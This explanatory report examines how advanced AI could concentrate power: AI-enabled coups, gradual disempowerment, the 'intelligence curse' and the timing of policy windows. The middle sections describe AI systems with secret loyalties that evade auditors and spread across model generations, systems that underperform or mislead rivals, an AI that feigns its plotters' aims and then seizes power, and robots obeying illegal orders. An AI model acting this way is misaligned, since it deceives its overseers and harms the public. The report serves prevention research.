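# Power concentration from advanced AI and when policy can still prevent it

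## What power concentration means and why timing matters

Power concentration is a shift that leaves fewer people able to get what they want over the resistance of others. Empires, monopolies and military juntas all concentrated power long before computers existed. The worry is that advanced AI could concentrate it much further by giving a company, a government or a few individuals economic and military strength that nobody else can check. A second worry is that the laws and institutions that might prevent this could stop working before anyone uses them.

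Few people study the problem. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile *Extreme power concentration* for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk. Hadshar also co-wrote a report on AI-enabled coups and commented on a draft of the definition below. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

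### Power, and how much of it a few already hold

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 essay by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who treated power as the probability that one party to a social relationship will carry out its will despite resistance. Under both definitions, power is relative. If everyone's AI tools double in usefulness, nobody gains power over anyone else, but a firm whose tools alone double does gain power, even if every customer is better off.

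Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when it meets three conditions. AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company with four fifths of a market does not qualify while a court can still break it up. Entrenchment is the most important condition, and sceptics focus on it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

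The condition about disempowerment is more awkward because it excludes a ruler with unlimited power who leaves everybody alone, even though everybody would still live at that ruler's discretion. For questions of prevention, it works better to define extreme power concentration more simply, as a state in which a very small group holds power that no person or institution can check, regardless of how the group uses it.

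By that standard the world is very unequal but nowhere near the extreme. The 80,000 Hours profile gives three rough markers: no country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1 per cent, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Newer economic figures differ only slightly. World output reached about $120 trillion in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Gallup, and the United States accounted for roughly 26 per cent of it, the European Union for 18 and China for 17. The profile lists Walmart as the largest company, with revenue of $680 billion, but Amazon has overtaken it in the ranking Fortune (2026) published in July, with more than $700 billion. That is about 0.6 per cent of world output, and it overstates Amazon's share because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers.

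*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 6 billion people, 74 per cent of humanity, in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from half of humanity in 2005. Only 7 per cent live in liberal democracies, which combine elections with courts and legislatures that constrain the executive. The scores rest partly on the judgement of country experts, so small changes mean little, but the change in the United States, home of the leading AI companies, is large. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, and their measure of legislative constraints on its government fell by a third in a single year. They attribute this to the presidency's accumulation of powers, so any concentration of power from AI would add to one already under way.

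### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on other people to drive the tanks, collect the taxes and keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse, stall or leak. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives this dependence as a reason for concern in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", including soldiers, officials and citizens willing to go along, and that an attempt fails when enough of them refuse.

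*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives further examples of this dependence. Security forces come from the population they police, so a government that harms that population too badly risks its guards turning on it or standing aside while others do. Ordinary administration, including tax collection, depends mostly on voluntary compliance. The paper also draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

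Large projects and companies have also needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, according to the 80,000 Hours profile. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have relied on generals and intelligence chiefs, and company leaders on boards and senior executives, any of whom can challenge the leader.

The need for other people's cooperation limits who can seize and hold power, but not reliably. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. The 80,000 Hours profile cites both cases and explains them with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that a coup can succeed with very few participants if the plotters keep everyone else from coordinating against them, and that other forces may hold back out of confusion, inertia or fear of bloodshed. Running a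 country afterwards requires many more people, but even a murderous regime can find them, as the Khmer Rouge did when it murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

AI could remove the check by doing the work that leaders now need people to do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems and so no longer has to persuade anyone. Strikes lose their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and the leader can later replace even the allies who helped. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes a state by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Forethought names three things that make such a coup more likely: singular loyalty (an AI system openly built to obey one person or a small group), secret loyalty (a system that appears to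 serve everyone but covertly serves one person or group), and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Kulveit and colleagues fear that power could also concentrate without a coup, through gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

Forethought's April 2025 argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those available at the time, and it assumes that institutions will be willing to deploy them. Much also depends on how the systems are built, because AI can be trained to refuse orders. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse requests that would help concentrate power illegitimately, even from Anthropic. This is at best a partial substitute for soldiers who can each refuse on their own conscience,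 because all copies of a model share the disposition its trainers gave it, and whoever controls the training can change that disposition.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control of nuclear weapons with averting worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience. Military competition gives governments a reason to replace human operators, since their generals may think it irresponsible to keep people who are slower than AI.

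### People who rule through AI, and AI that rules

This report is about power that people hold through AI. Much writing on AI risk instead concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and end up in control.

Success at alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend, would go a long way towards preventing an AI takeover. But it would not by itself stop a person from ordering an obedient system to seize a country, and it would make that order safer for them to give. The 80,000 Hours profile lists fear of misaligned AI among the things that might deter would-be usurpers, since the system could turn on them.

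A human power grab can turn into an AI takeover. Forethought describes a coup in which the plotters use an AI system that only pretends to share their aims. The coup succeeds for a while, and then the system takes power from them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, argued that this is likely because someone who seizes power with AI must trust the AI to do it and cannot easily use other humans to keep it in check. The 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that many scenarios would mix the two and that neither is obviously much worse, but it treats them separately because some of the dynamics are specific to human actors. They also require different prevention measures. For example, a rule about who may command military AI can constrain a president but does little to stop an AI system from seizing power for itself.

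### How AI is made, and who has the means

Training an AI model means using chips to process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model takes far less equipment. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

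AI chips are processors designed for this kind of arithmetic, and data centres are the buildings that house, power and cool thousands of them. Very few companies control either. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Amazon's share of world output, by contrast, is only 0.6 per cent. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, shares of computing capacity may become a better guide to power than shares of today's economy. This concentration also helps regulators, as Barnett stresses, because inspectors can find and count chips that sit in a few large buildings.

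Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, whether or not it releases the system. Outsiders may know little about what such a system can do. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the think tank IFP says a widening gap between internal and public models could give the developer economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion.

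The most consequential internal use of AI is to do AI research. The systems write the code, run the experiments and increasingly choose which experiments to try. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate this work fully by 2028. In a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, AI does over 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. One product of this research is algorithmic progress, which means better methods that need less computation to reach a given level of ability.

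An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, so that each generation helps build a better one sooner. It is still unclear whether this automation has begun to speed up progress. IFP compares Anthropic's own measurements, which put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, with those of the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

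A developer might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including armed states. A developer could also make a temporary lead last by more ordinary means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions filing patents on an unprecedented scale and shaping regulation while it still has the influence to do so.

### The timing problem

The policy window for a measure against power concentration is the period when the measure has enough support to be adopted and would still work. Let S be the date when support becomes sufficient, L the time needed to pass and implement the measure, and E the date after which it no longer works. The measure succeeds only if S + L comes before E. This is not guaranteed, and if S falls after E, there is no window.

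A training compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model. It works while dangerous models need large clusters of chips that inspectors can find. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, then at the slow rate, with the same chips and training time, an equally capable model will need about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. At the fast rate it will need fewer than 30 in two years, leaving no large cluster for inspectors to find. Because the range is so wide, nobody can put a date on E.

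L is long because regulatory processes take years. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* finds this mismatch with the speed of AI in all its scenarios of the future. S may come late. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive international inspections today, but might if they came to see inspections as the alternative to a catastrophic race. IFP expects strong public demand for action once serious harm begins, but worries that it would produce hasty measures such as a ban on data centres. Detection lag, the time between a dangerous development and its discovery by someone able to act on it, delays S further. Support can also fade after it forms, as economies and armies come to depend on AI and AI developers grow richer and lobby harder.

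A point of no return is the moment after which a loss of governing ability cannot be reversed, and Barnett judges that nobody can currently identify one in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained it. Barnett classifies some losses as recoverable, including those from AI companies' political influence and from a state's refusal to admit inspectors, but classifies algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo.

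Barnett asks whether governments that want to restrain AI will still be able to. Power concentration adds a difficulty, because the people gaining power may be the officials who would have to act, or executives with the means to dissuade them. Unlike a chemical spill, a concentration of power can weaken the agency that has to respond to it. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that people in authority might simply remove safeguards that had become inconvenient. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but still wants them in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. This is partly because some safeguards, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, cannot be removed by one leader acting alone, and partly because leaders might never contemplate seizing power without a clear opportunity.

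## The view that a small group could seize power with AI

The coups that Forethought describes depend on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running public administration, persuading people and breaking into computers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also assume that these systems can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers. In April 2025, they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined the technology.

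In their report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say they think AI company executives, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup. In the scenarios they find most plausible, someone first seeks a moderate amount of power and only later tries to take more. The motive could be vanity, ideology or a sincere belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe. They explain the means and opportunity for a coup but make no claim about how common such people are, so readers have to judge how likely an attempt is.

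### How many workers one company could run

To estimate the size of an AI workforce, Forethought divides the computing capacity that one company might own by the amount of computation that one human brain performs. The capacity figure comes from Epoch AI, which projected in 2024 that by 2030 the largest AI company would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Forethought assumes that the company gets 40 per cent of that in practice:

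10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations a second.

Published estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At those rates, 10²³ operations a second could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as a brain. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the roughly 1,800 hours that the average American worker works.

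| Operations per second in one human brain | Copies running at once | Human workers needed to match their hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The ten-thousand-fold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain. Errors in the other inputs matter much less. If Epoch AI's projection is double the true figure, or if the company reserves half its chips for training new models, the number of copies only halves.

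The range does not account for uncertainty in a more important assumption. Forethought supposes that AI will match top experts while using no more computation than a brain does. If a system needed a hundred times as much, the range would fall to between 10,000 and 100 million copies. Forethought instead thinks the high end, ten billion copies or more, is more likely, because recent AI progress suggests to it that the lower estimates of the brain's computation are closer to the truth. It also expects further reductions in computation, for example from sending easy requests to smaller models.

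Forethought concludes that one company could direct orders of magnitude more labour to military research, hacking and strategic planning than the entire world does now. This follows easily from the top of the range but less obviously from the bottom, because five million AI workers would equal only a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work full-time in research and development worldwide. At the bottom, the claim depends on each of these fields employing a small fraction of the 20 million, or on AI workers being much more skilled. Still, even five million workers is more than three times the number Amazon employs, and they could all answer to one person.

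The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a human, around the clock, does as much thinking in one day as a human does in 30 eight-hour days. But it uses ten times as much computation as one running at human speed, so the company can run only a tenth as many.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

A large workforce is useful to a plotter only if it obeys. Forethought does not expect AI systems to have singular loyalty (open obedience to a leader) by default, because people will probably push for AI that also follows the law, especially in armies and governments. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems long before they consider a coup, and they can appeal to real authority. A president can truthfully say that civil servants are supposed to carry out the president's policies and soldiers are supposed to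 obey their commander-in-chief.

Human officials have the same duties, and sometimes they refuse orders. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. It is hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may disagree about what the law requires. An AI system may also know less about the situation than an official would and be easier to fool with a false account of events. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgement to a human operator. An autonomous weapon that guarded against coups would have to refuse some orders even when a general insisted they were lawful, and generals may not want to buy one.

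Commercial pressure could lead an AI company to leave ethical limits out of its systems. Forethought describes a hypothetical firm that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want the system to have ethical limits, but managers object that these would slow the work, so the firm trains it to follow any legal instruction. An executive later tells the system to give the next model a secret loyalty, and it complies if no law forbids this.

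A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden allegiance to a person or group. It differs from an ordinary backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only when the model receives certain rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would flexibly serve that person or group, even in situations nobody had planned for, as a human spy does. Secret loyalty also resembles what AI safety researchers call scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from its developers, except that somebody creates the loyalty on purpose rather than it emerging from training by accident.

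Forethought judged that installing a secret loyalty in a prominent model was still very hard in 2025. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but the deception was crude, and the training took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Forethought expects this to become easier once AI systems do the research. A chief executive could then assign the work to them without involving anyone else.

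The first secretly loyal generation of AI would be the hardest to make, because other models or the remaining staff might detect and oppose it. Once such systems were in use throughout the company, each generation could make the next one secretly loyal too. The loyalty could also spread to customers' systems. A defence contractor might use the leading company's AI to design drones, and that AI could pass on its loyalty or leave a flaw for whoever it was loyal to to exploit later. By the time an army tested the drones, the tampering might be several generations old, and Forethought expects it to be very hard to detect, especially for auditors whose AI is weaker than the company's.

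This chain of events is the most speculative part of the report. The loyalty would have to survive every round of retraining, including retraining by customers, and the systems would still have to recognise and obey their principal years later. The experiments Forethought cites show that a model can hide a goal, but not that it can pass the goal on to a successor.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI could give a small group an advantage even if no government or army had adopted AI widely. Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer organisations will be able to build the best systems. The cost of developing a leading model was growing 2.5-fold a year, governments might merge national efforts into a single project, and the first developer to automate AI research might gain a large lead over the others.

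Forethought also lists trends in the other direction. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computation needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so less wealthy developers can catch up after a year or two. So far the top of the field has not narrowed. As of April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the only developers that had ever led a difficult science benchmark. According to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the same three companies were still within a few months of one another in June 2026.

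Access could also narrow within each organisation. Companies already use models for months before they release them, and some employees can use "helpful-only" versions, which lack most of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If a model could design weapons, its developer would probably restrict it even among staff. But an executive might demand an exemption to work faster, and a head of state might demand one, citing national security. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs. If AI took over those jobs, senior leaders might be the only people left with access.

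Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access reinforce one another. An executive with openly obedient systems can order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Exclusive access helps an executive hide that work, and it gives a head of state the best available advice on how to get obedient AI into the army. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a secretly loyal system can fully help whoever it serves while underperforming for everyone else or giving rivals bad advice.

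Forethought illustrates this with a fictional "Project Prometheus", a single US government AI programme set up in 2030. Its director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director. Later, the director fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology and makes all future systems secretly loyal to the director. An AI system that nobody else can use advises this step. Outside experts test the new systems but do not detect the loyalty, because the project's AI is far ahead of theirs. The army deploys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director uses them to seize the government. The director has lawful authority and is worried about the public good at the start, and plans a coup only late in the story.

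### How a coup might unfold

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few people. Besides the sixty troops in Dahomey and the ten soldiers in Ghana, Forethought cites the 150 who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon. French troops restored M'Ba within days, which makes Gabon a weaker example. None of the three countries was an established democracy, and Forethought acknowledges that coups are rare in mature democracies and tend to occur in states that mix democratic and autocratic features.

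Its explanation is that soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter can expect to fail. Machines would have no such loyalty unless their designers gave it to them. The historical cases therefore support only the claim that a small force can take a capital if everyone else stands aside. To succeed in a country like the United States, plotters would need AI both to provide the force and to keep the rest of the army from intervening.

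**Automated armed forces.** Suppose two great powers are close to war and AI research is improving weapons very quickly. Generals who would normally test autonomous robots for years decide that waiting is more dangerous than deploying them early. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. Months later, the head of state gives an illegal order, with a legal justification drafted by an AI adviser. The justification relies on a loophole that human officers would not take seriously, but the robots were trained to follow the letter of the law, and enough of them obey for the head of state to seize power.

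The plotter could also be someone outside the chain of command. An executive whose company had made the military systems secretly loyal could give the same order. So could someone with far better hacking tools than the army's defenders have. Forethought points out that hacking an entire army could be more feasible if most contractors used the same leading AI to design their weapons, because the weapons might share the same flaws. The attacker could take over only some of the weapons and disable the rest, which would keep those units from defending the government.

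**A privately built force.** Raising an army large enough to challenge a state currently takes many people a long time, so nobody can do it in secret. Forethought thinks AI could remove the need for most of those people, first in weapons research and then in manufacturing. A head of state might abuse military procurement to assemble a personal guard.

A company executive would more plausibly begin with ordinary business. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates AI research, replaces its employees, and then expands into other industries until it owns a vast number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. Until that order, the company may have done nothing illegal. Forethought compares this with Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution became a military lead. It also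 notes that British industry belonged to thousands of firms and needed workers to run its machines, while a single owner might control an industrial base that runs on AI.

**An elected leader.** Political scientists use the term backsliding for the process in which a leader works within the political system to remove the checks on their own power. Forethought cites Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. Without AI the process can stop or reverse, as it did when Polish voters removed their governing party in 2023. Forethought argues that AI would help at several stages:

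- Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opponent investigated for every minor offence and leave allies alone.
- Officials who might refuse an improper order, including those who run elections, could give way to obedient AI systems.
- A leader with exclusive access to the best political and legal advice could win larger majorities and find weaknesses in the constitution.
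- If the state drew most of its revenue from AI companies, its leader would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. Political scientists have observed something similar in countries that live on oil.

In Forethought's scenario, the leader finally stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, takes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature, none of which requires military robots.

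Officers could also stage a coup with AI advice alone. If most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice, plotters who control it could use it to tell every commander at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Many coups have relied on creating this impression, which plotters usually have to do with a captured radio station.

Forethought leaves out some routes, such as a company growing faster than the rest of the economy until it has lawfully bought control of most of the country's resources.

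### How likely the different routes are

A coup gives its leaders control of only one country, but Forethought suggests in its LessWrong post about the report that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start by seizing the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and then expand.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. A writer using the name nonplus published the post on 26 November through Forethought's newsletter.

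Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The largest routes are these:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI (route A1).
- The head of government of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company (route D2).

Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the risk. According to nonplus, the main obstacle to these routes is the government of the company's home country, which can see the company's power growing and intervene.

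These figures differ in emphasis from the 2025 report, which features company executives heavily as the people best placed to create secret loyalties. Route A1 need not involve a coup, since the autocrat already rules and only has to win the international competition. A company acting alone faces a government that should stop it, but in Route D2 that government would be its partner.

nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Such a model can keep the estimates consistent with one another, but it cannot make them more accurate than its inputs. The 23 per cent also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century with alignment solved. Someone who gives that an even chance would count it as about 12 percentage points of overall risk, plus whatever risk they see if alignment fails. The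 ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the total, because nonplus gives a reason for it that others can examine.

### Slow armies, strong governments and unreliable AI

Forethought accepts that flawed command, secret loyalties in weapons and mass hacking could help a small group seize power only if an army has already deployed autonomous systems, and that militaries will be cautious about deploying them. But it argues that competition between states will speed up adoption, particularly once AI is improving weapons faster than human researchers could, and that plotters may need only a few automated battalions.

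The reply is persuasive if an intelligence explosion happens. If AI progress is more gradual, armies will have years to find and fix a bad command structure, and the risk from this route falls a lot. The risk from the elected leader's route falls much less, because it relies on software for offices, courts and campaigns, which governments can adopt faster than weapons. Heads of government account for most of the risk in nonplus's estimate, and they have the least need for robot soldiers.

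Another objection is that a state would stop any company that threatened it. nonplus gives this reason for the low figure for company leaders. Forethought answers that the usual legal tools are slow and narrow. Antitrust cases often last years, American law permits monopolies that do not behave anti-competitively, and few government powers can target a single firm. A chief executive could also hide the company's size behind subsidiaries and lobby for delay, which is generally easier than getting a government to act.

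All of this concerns governments that treat the company as a competition problem. A government that feared for its survival could use emergency powers and send in troops without first winning an antitrust case. So the objection is strong when the threat is visible, but much weaker against secret loyalty, because the government then buys the dangerous systems itself without knowing they are dangerous.

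Dependence could weaken governments as well. Cotra compares AI with the police car, which police needed once criminals had cars. Similarly, once other countries' armies run on AI, every army will depend on it for protection. A government that depends on AI would find it hard to shut down its supplier. It can switch to a rival while several companies remain within months of one another, but how long this lasts depends on the speed of progress. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone will produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. In that case, a rival four months behind might be too far behind to replace the supplier.

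Plotters would also have to rely on the same imperfect AI as everyone else. They cannot rehearse a coup, and a malfunction could ruin it. Forethought expects that armies will mostly deploy systems that have had no training on coups, so even the person giving the orders may not know whether the systems will obey. This uncertainty deters plotters, but it would deter them less if they had exclusive access to better AI that could predict which systems would obey.

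Forethought's other reply is that a coup only requires the plotters to believe the AI is trustworthy, whether or not it is. Obvious misalignment would deter most of them, but a system that hid its own aims would not, so a coup could turn into an AI takeover. One commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post thought that if AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, alignment was probably working. Another replied that misaligned systems might leave a human leader in place while that leader was useful to them.

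## The view that the public could lose power without a coup

Forethought describes an elected leader who has less reason to care whether citizens prosper once the state draws most of its revenue from AI companies. Several writers think the public could lose its power through this change even if nobody tried to seize it. Companies would replace workers to cut costs, and governments would automate offices to save money. Each decision would be legal, and most would look sensible at the time.

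### Economies, cultures and states that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the process in detail. Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also need human work and thought to run, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, skilled and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

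For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to workers. They spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and ordinary households lose much of their influence over what companies produce. Employers will find it hard to avoid automating, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a competitor that does not. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do a job has little reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for AI.

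Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking fraction of the economy. This would be hard to notice because output and living standards could both be rising. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Their argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep harmful ideas in circulation without that limit. They give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Conversations with it went viral and entered the training data of later models, and some models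 from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people shared the conversations and journalists wrote about them, so it is weak evidence that culture could spread without people.

States have their own reasons to automate. AI officials would cost less than human ones and would not build power bases of their own, and a government that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals. Citizens could keep the vote while AI systems drafted most laws and advised politicians on existing law. If the law became too complex for people to follow without AI, they would find it harder to challenge.

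These systems can keep one another in check, as when a state regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can just as easily do damage. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape the law and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly use its profits to lobby for rules that let it replace more workers, and so earn larger profits. Attempts to protect the public can also backfire. For example, a government that controls AI-generated media for this purpose gains power over what voters hear.

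Some of the power that people lose in this way could pass to AI systems that nobody effectively directs, rather than to other people. Gradual disempowerment therefore becomes extreme power concentration only if a small group still controls the AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in consumer spending, and either could cut off investment in AI well before people became irrelevant. Gradual disempowerment would happen only if automation were fast enough to weaken the public but not so fast that the public revolted while it still could.

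### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a state that gets its revenue from AI with one that gets it from oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in power. A government that earns its money from oil has less need of a productive population, so it has less reason to build schools or run fair courts. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive in a state whose revenue comes from AI.

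Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse will be taking hold as AI companies' share of tax revenue rises towards these levels. They expect it to be stronger than the oil version, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

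Resource-rich states have a mixed record, despite the term "resource curse". Drago and Laine themselves quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that regimes like Oman's were generous because the threat of revolt gave rulers a reason to buy support with public services.

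Oman is good evidence against the prediction that people in such states must end up poor, but it isn't evidence that they keep political power, since the Omanis who received these services could not vote the sultan out. Drago and Laine also doubt that autocrats funded by AI would have to be so generous, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts much less threatening.

Norway is the more important exception, because it stayed democratic. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that states with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it discovered oil.

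Rose Hadshar offered another explanation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which is that Norway may be safe because it depends less on oil. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, compared with closer to 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If so, Norway's example is not very reassuring, since Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

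The Democratic Republic of Congo is a problem for this explanation. It gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, yet almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Institutions and a history of war evidently make an enormous difference between countries with similar levels of dependence. Causation may also run the other way, because a corrupt or violent government may prevent other industries from developing, which leaves oil or minerals with a large share of revenue.

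These cases support the claim that resource money is dangerous where institutions are already weak. None of them involves an old democracy that came to draw 90 per cent of its revenue from a single industry, so they do not show what would happen to one. If Masi and Ricciuti are right, much depends on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives. That is worrying for the United States, where Nord and colleagues found that legislative constraints have recently weakened.

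### Why rulers shared power in the first place

According to an older argument, democracy depends on ordinary people being useful. Dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of recorded history, and voting by most adults became common only in the last two centuries, alongside industry and mass armies. If rulers shared power because they needed people as workers and soldiers, automation could remove that reason.

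von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research on why elites accepted democracy. One theory concerns what they stood to lose. The poor may vote to redistribute wealth, which frightens the rich most when inequality is high and when their wealth cannot move. An owner of land or oil wells cannot take them abroad, while an investor with more mobile capital can threaten to leave if taxes rise too far. As economies developed, capital became more mobile and incomes more equal, and elites had less to fear from elections.

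Elites also needed soldiers and skilled workers, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, drawing on Tilly. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, which fits this argument.

Von Knebel argues that democracies then lasted partly because they performed well. One study found that GDP per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country democratises. Democracies have also tended to win their wars, and they did not have to process all the information needed to plan an economy, which the Soviet Union struggled to do. AI might weaken each advantage by automating research, replacing loyal soldiers and helping a central planner handle large amounts of data.

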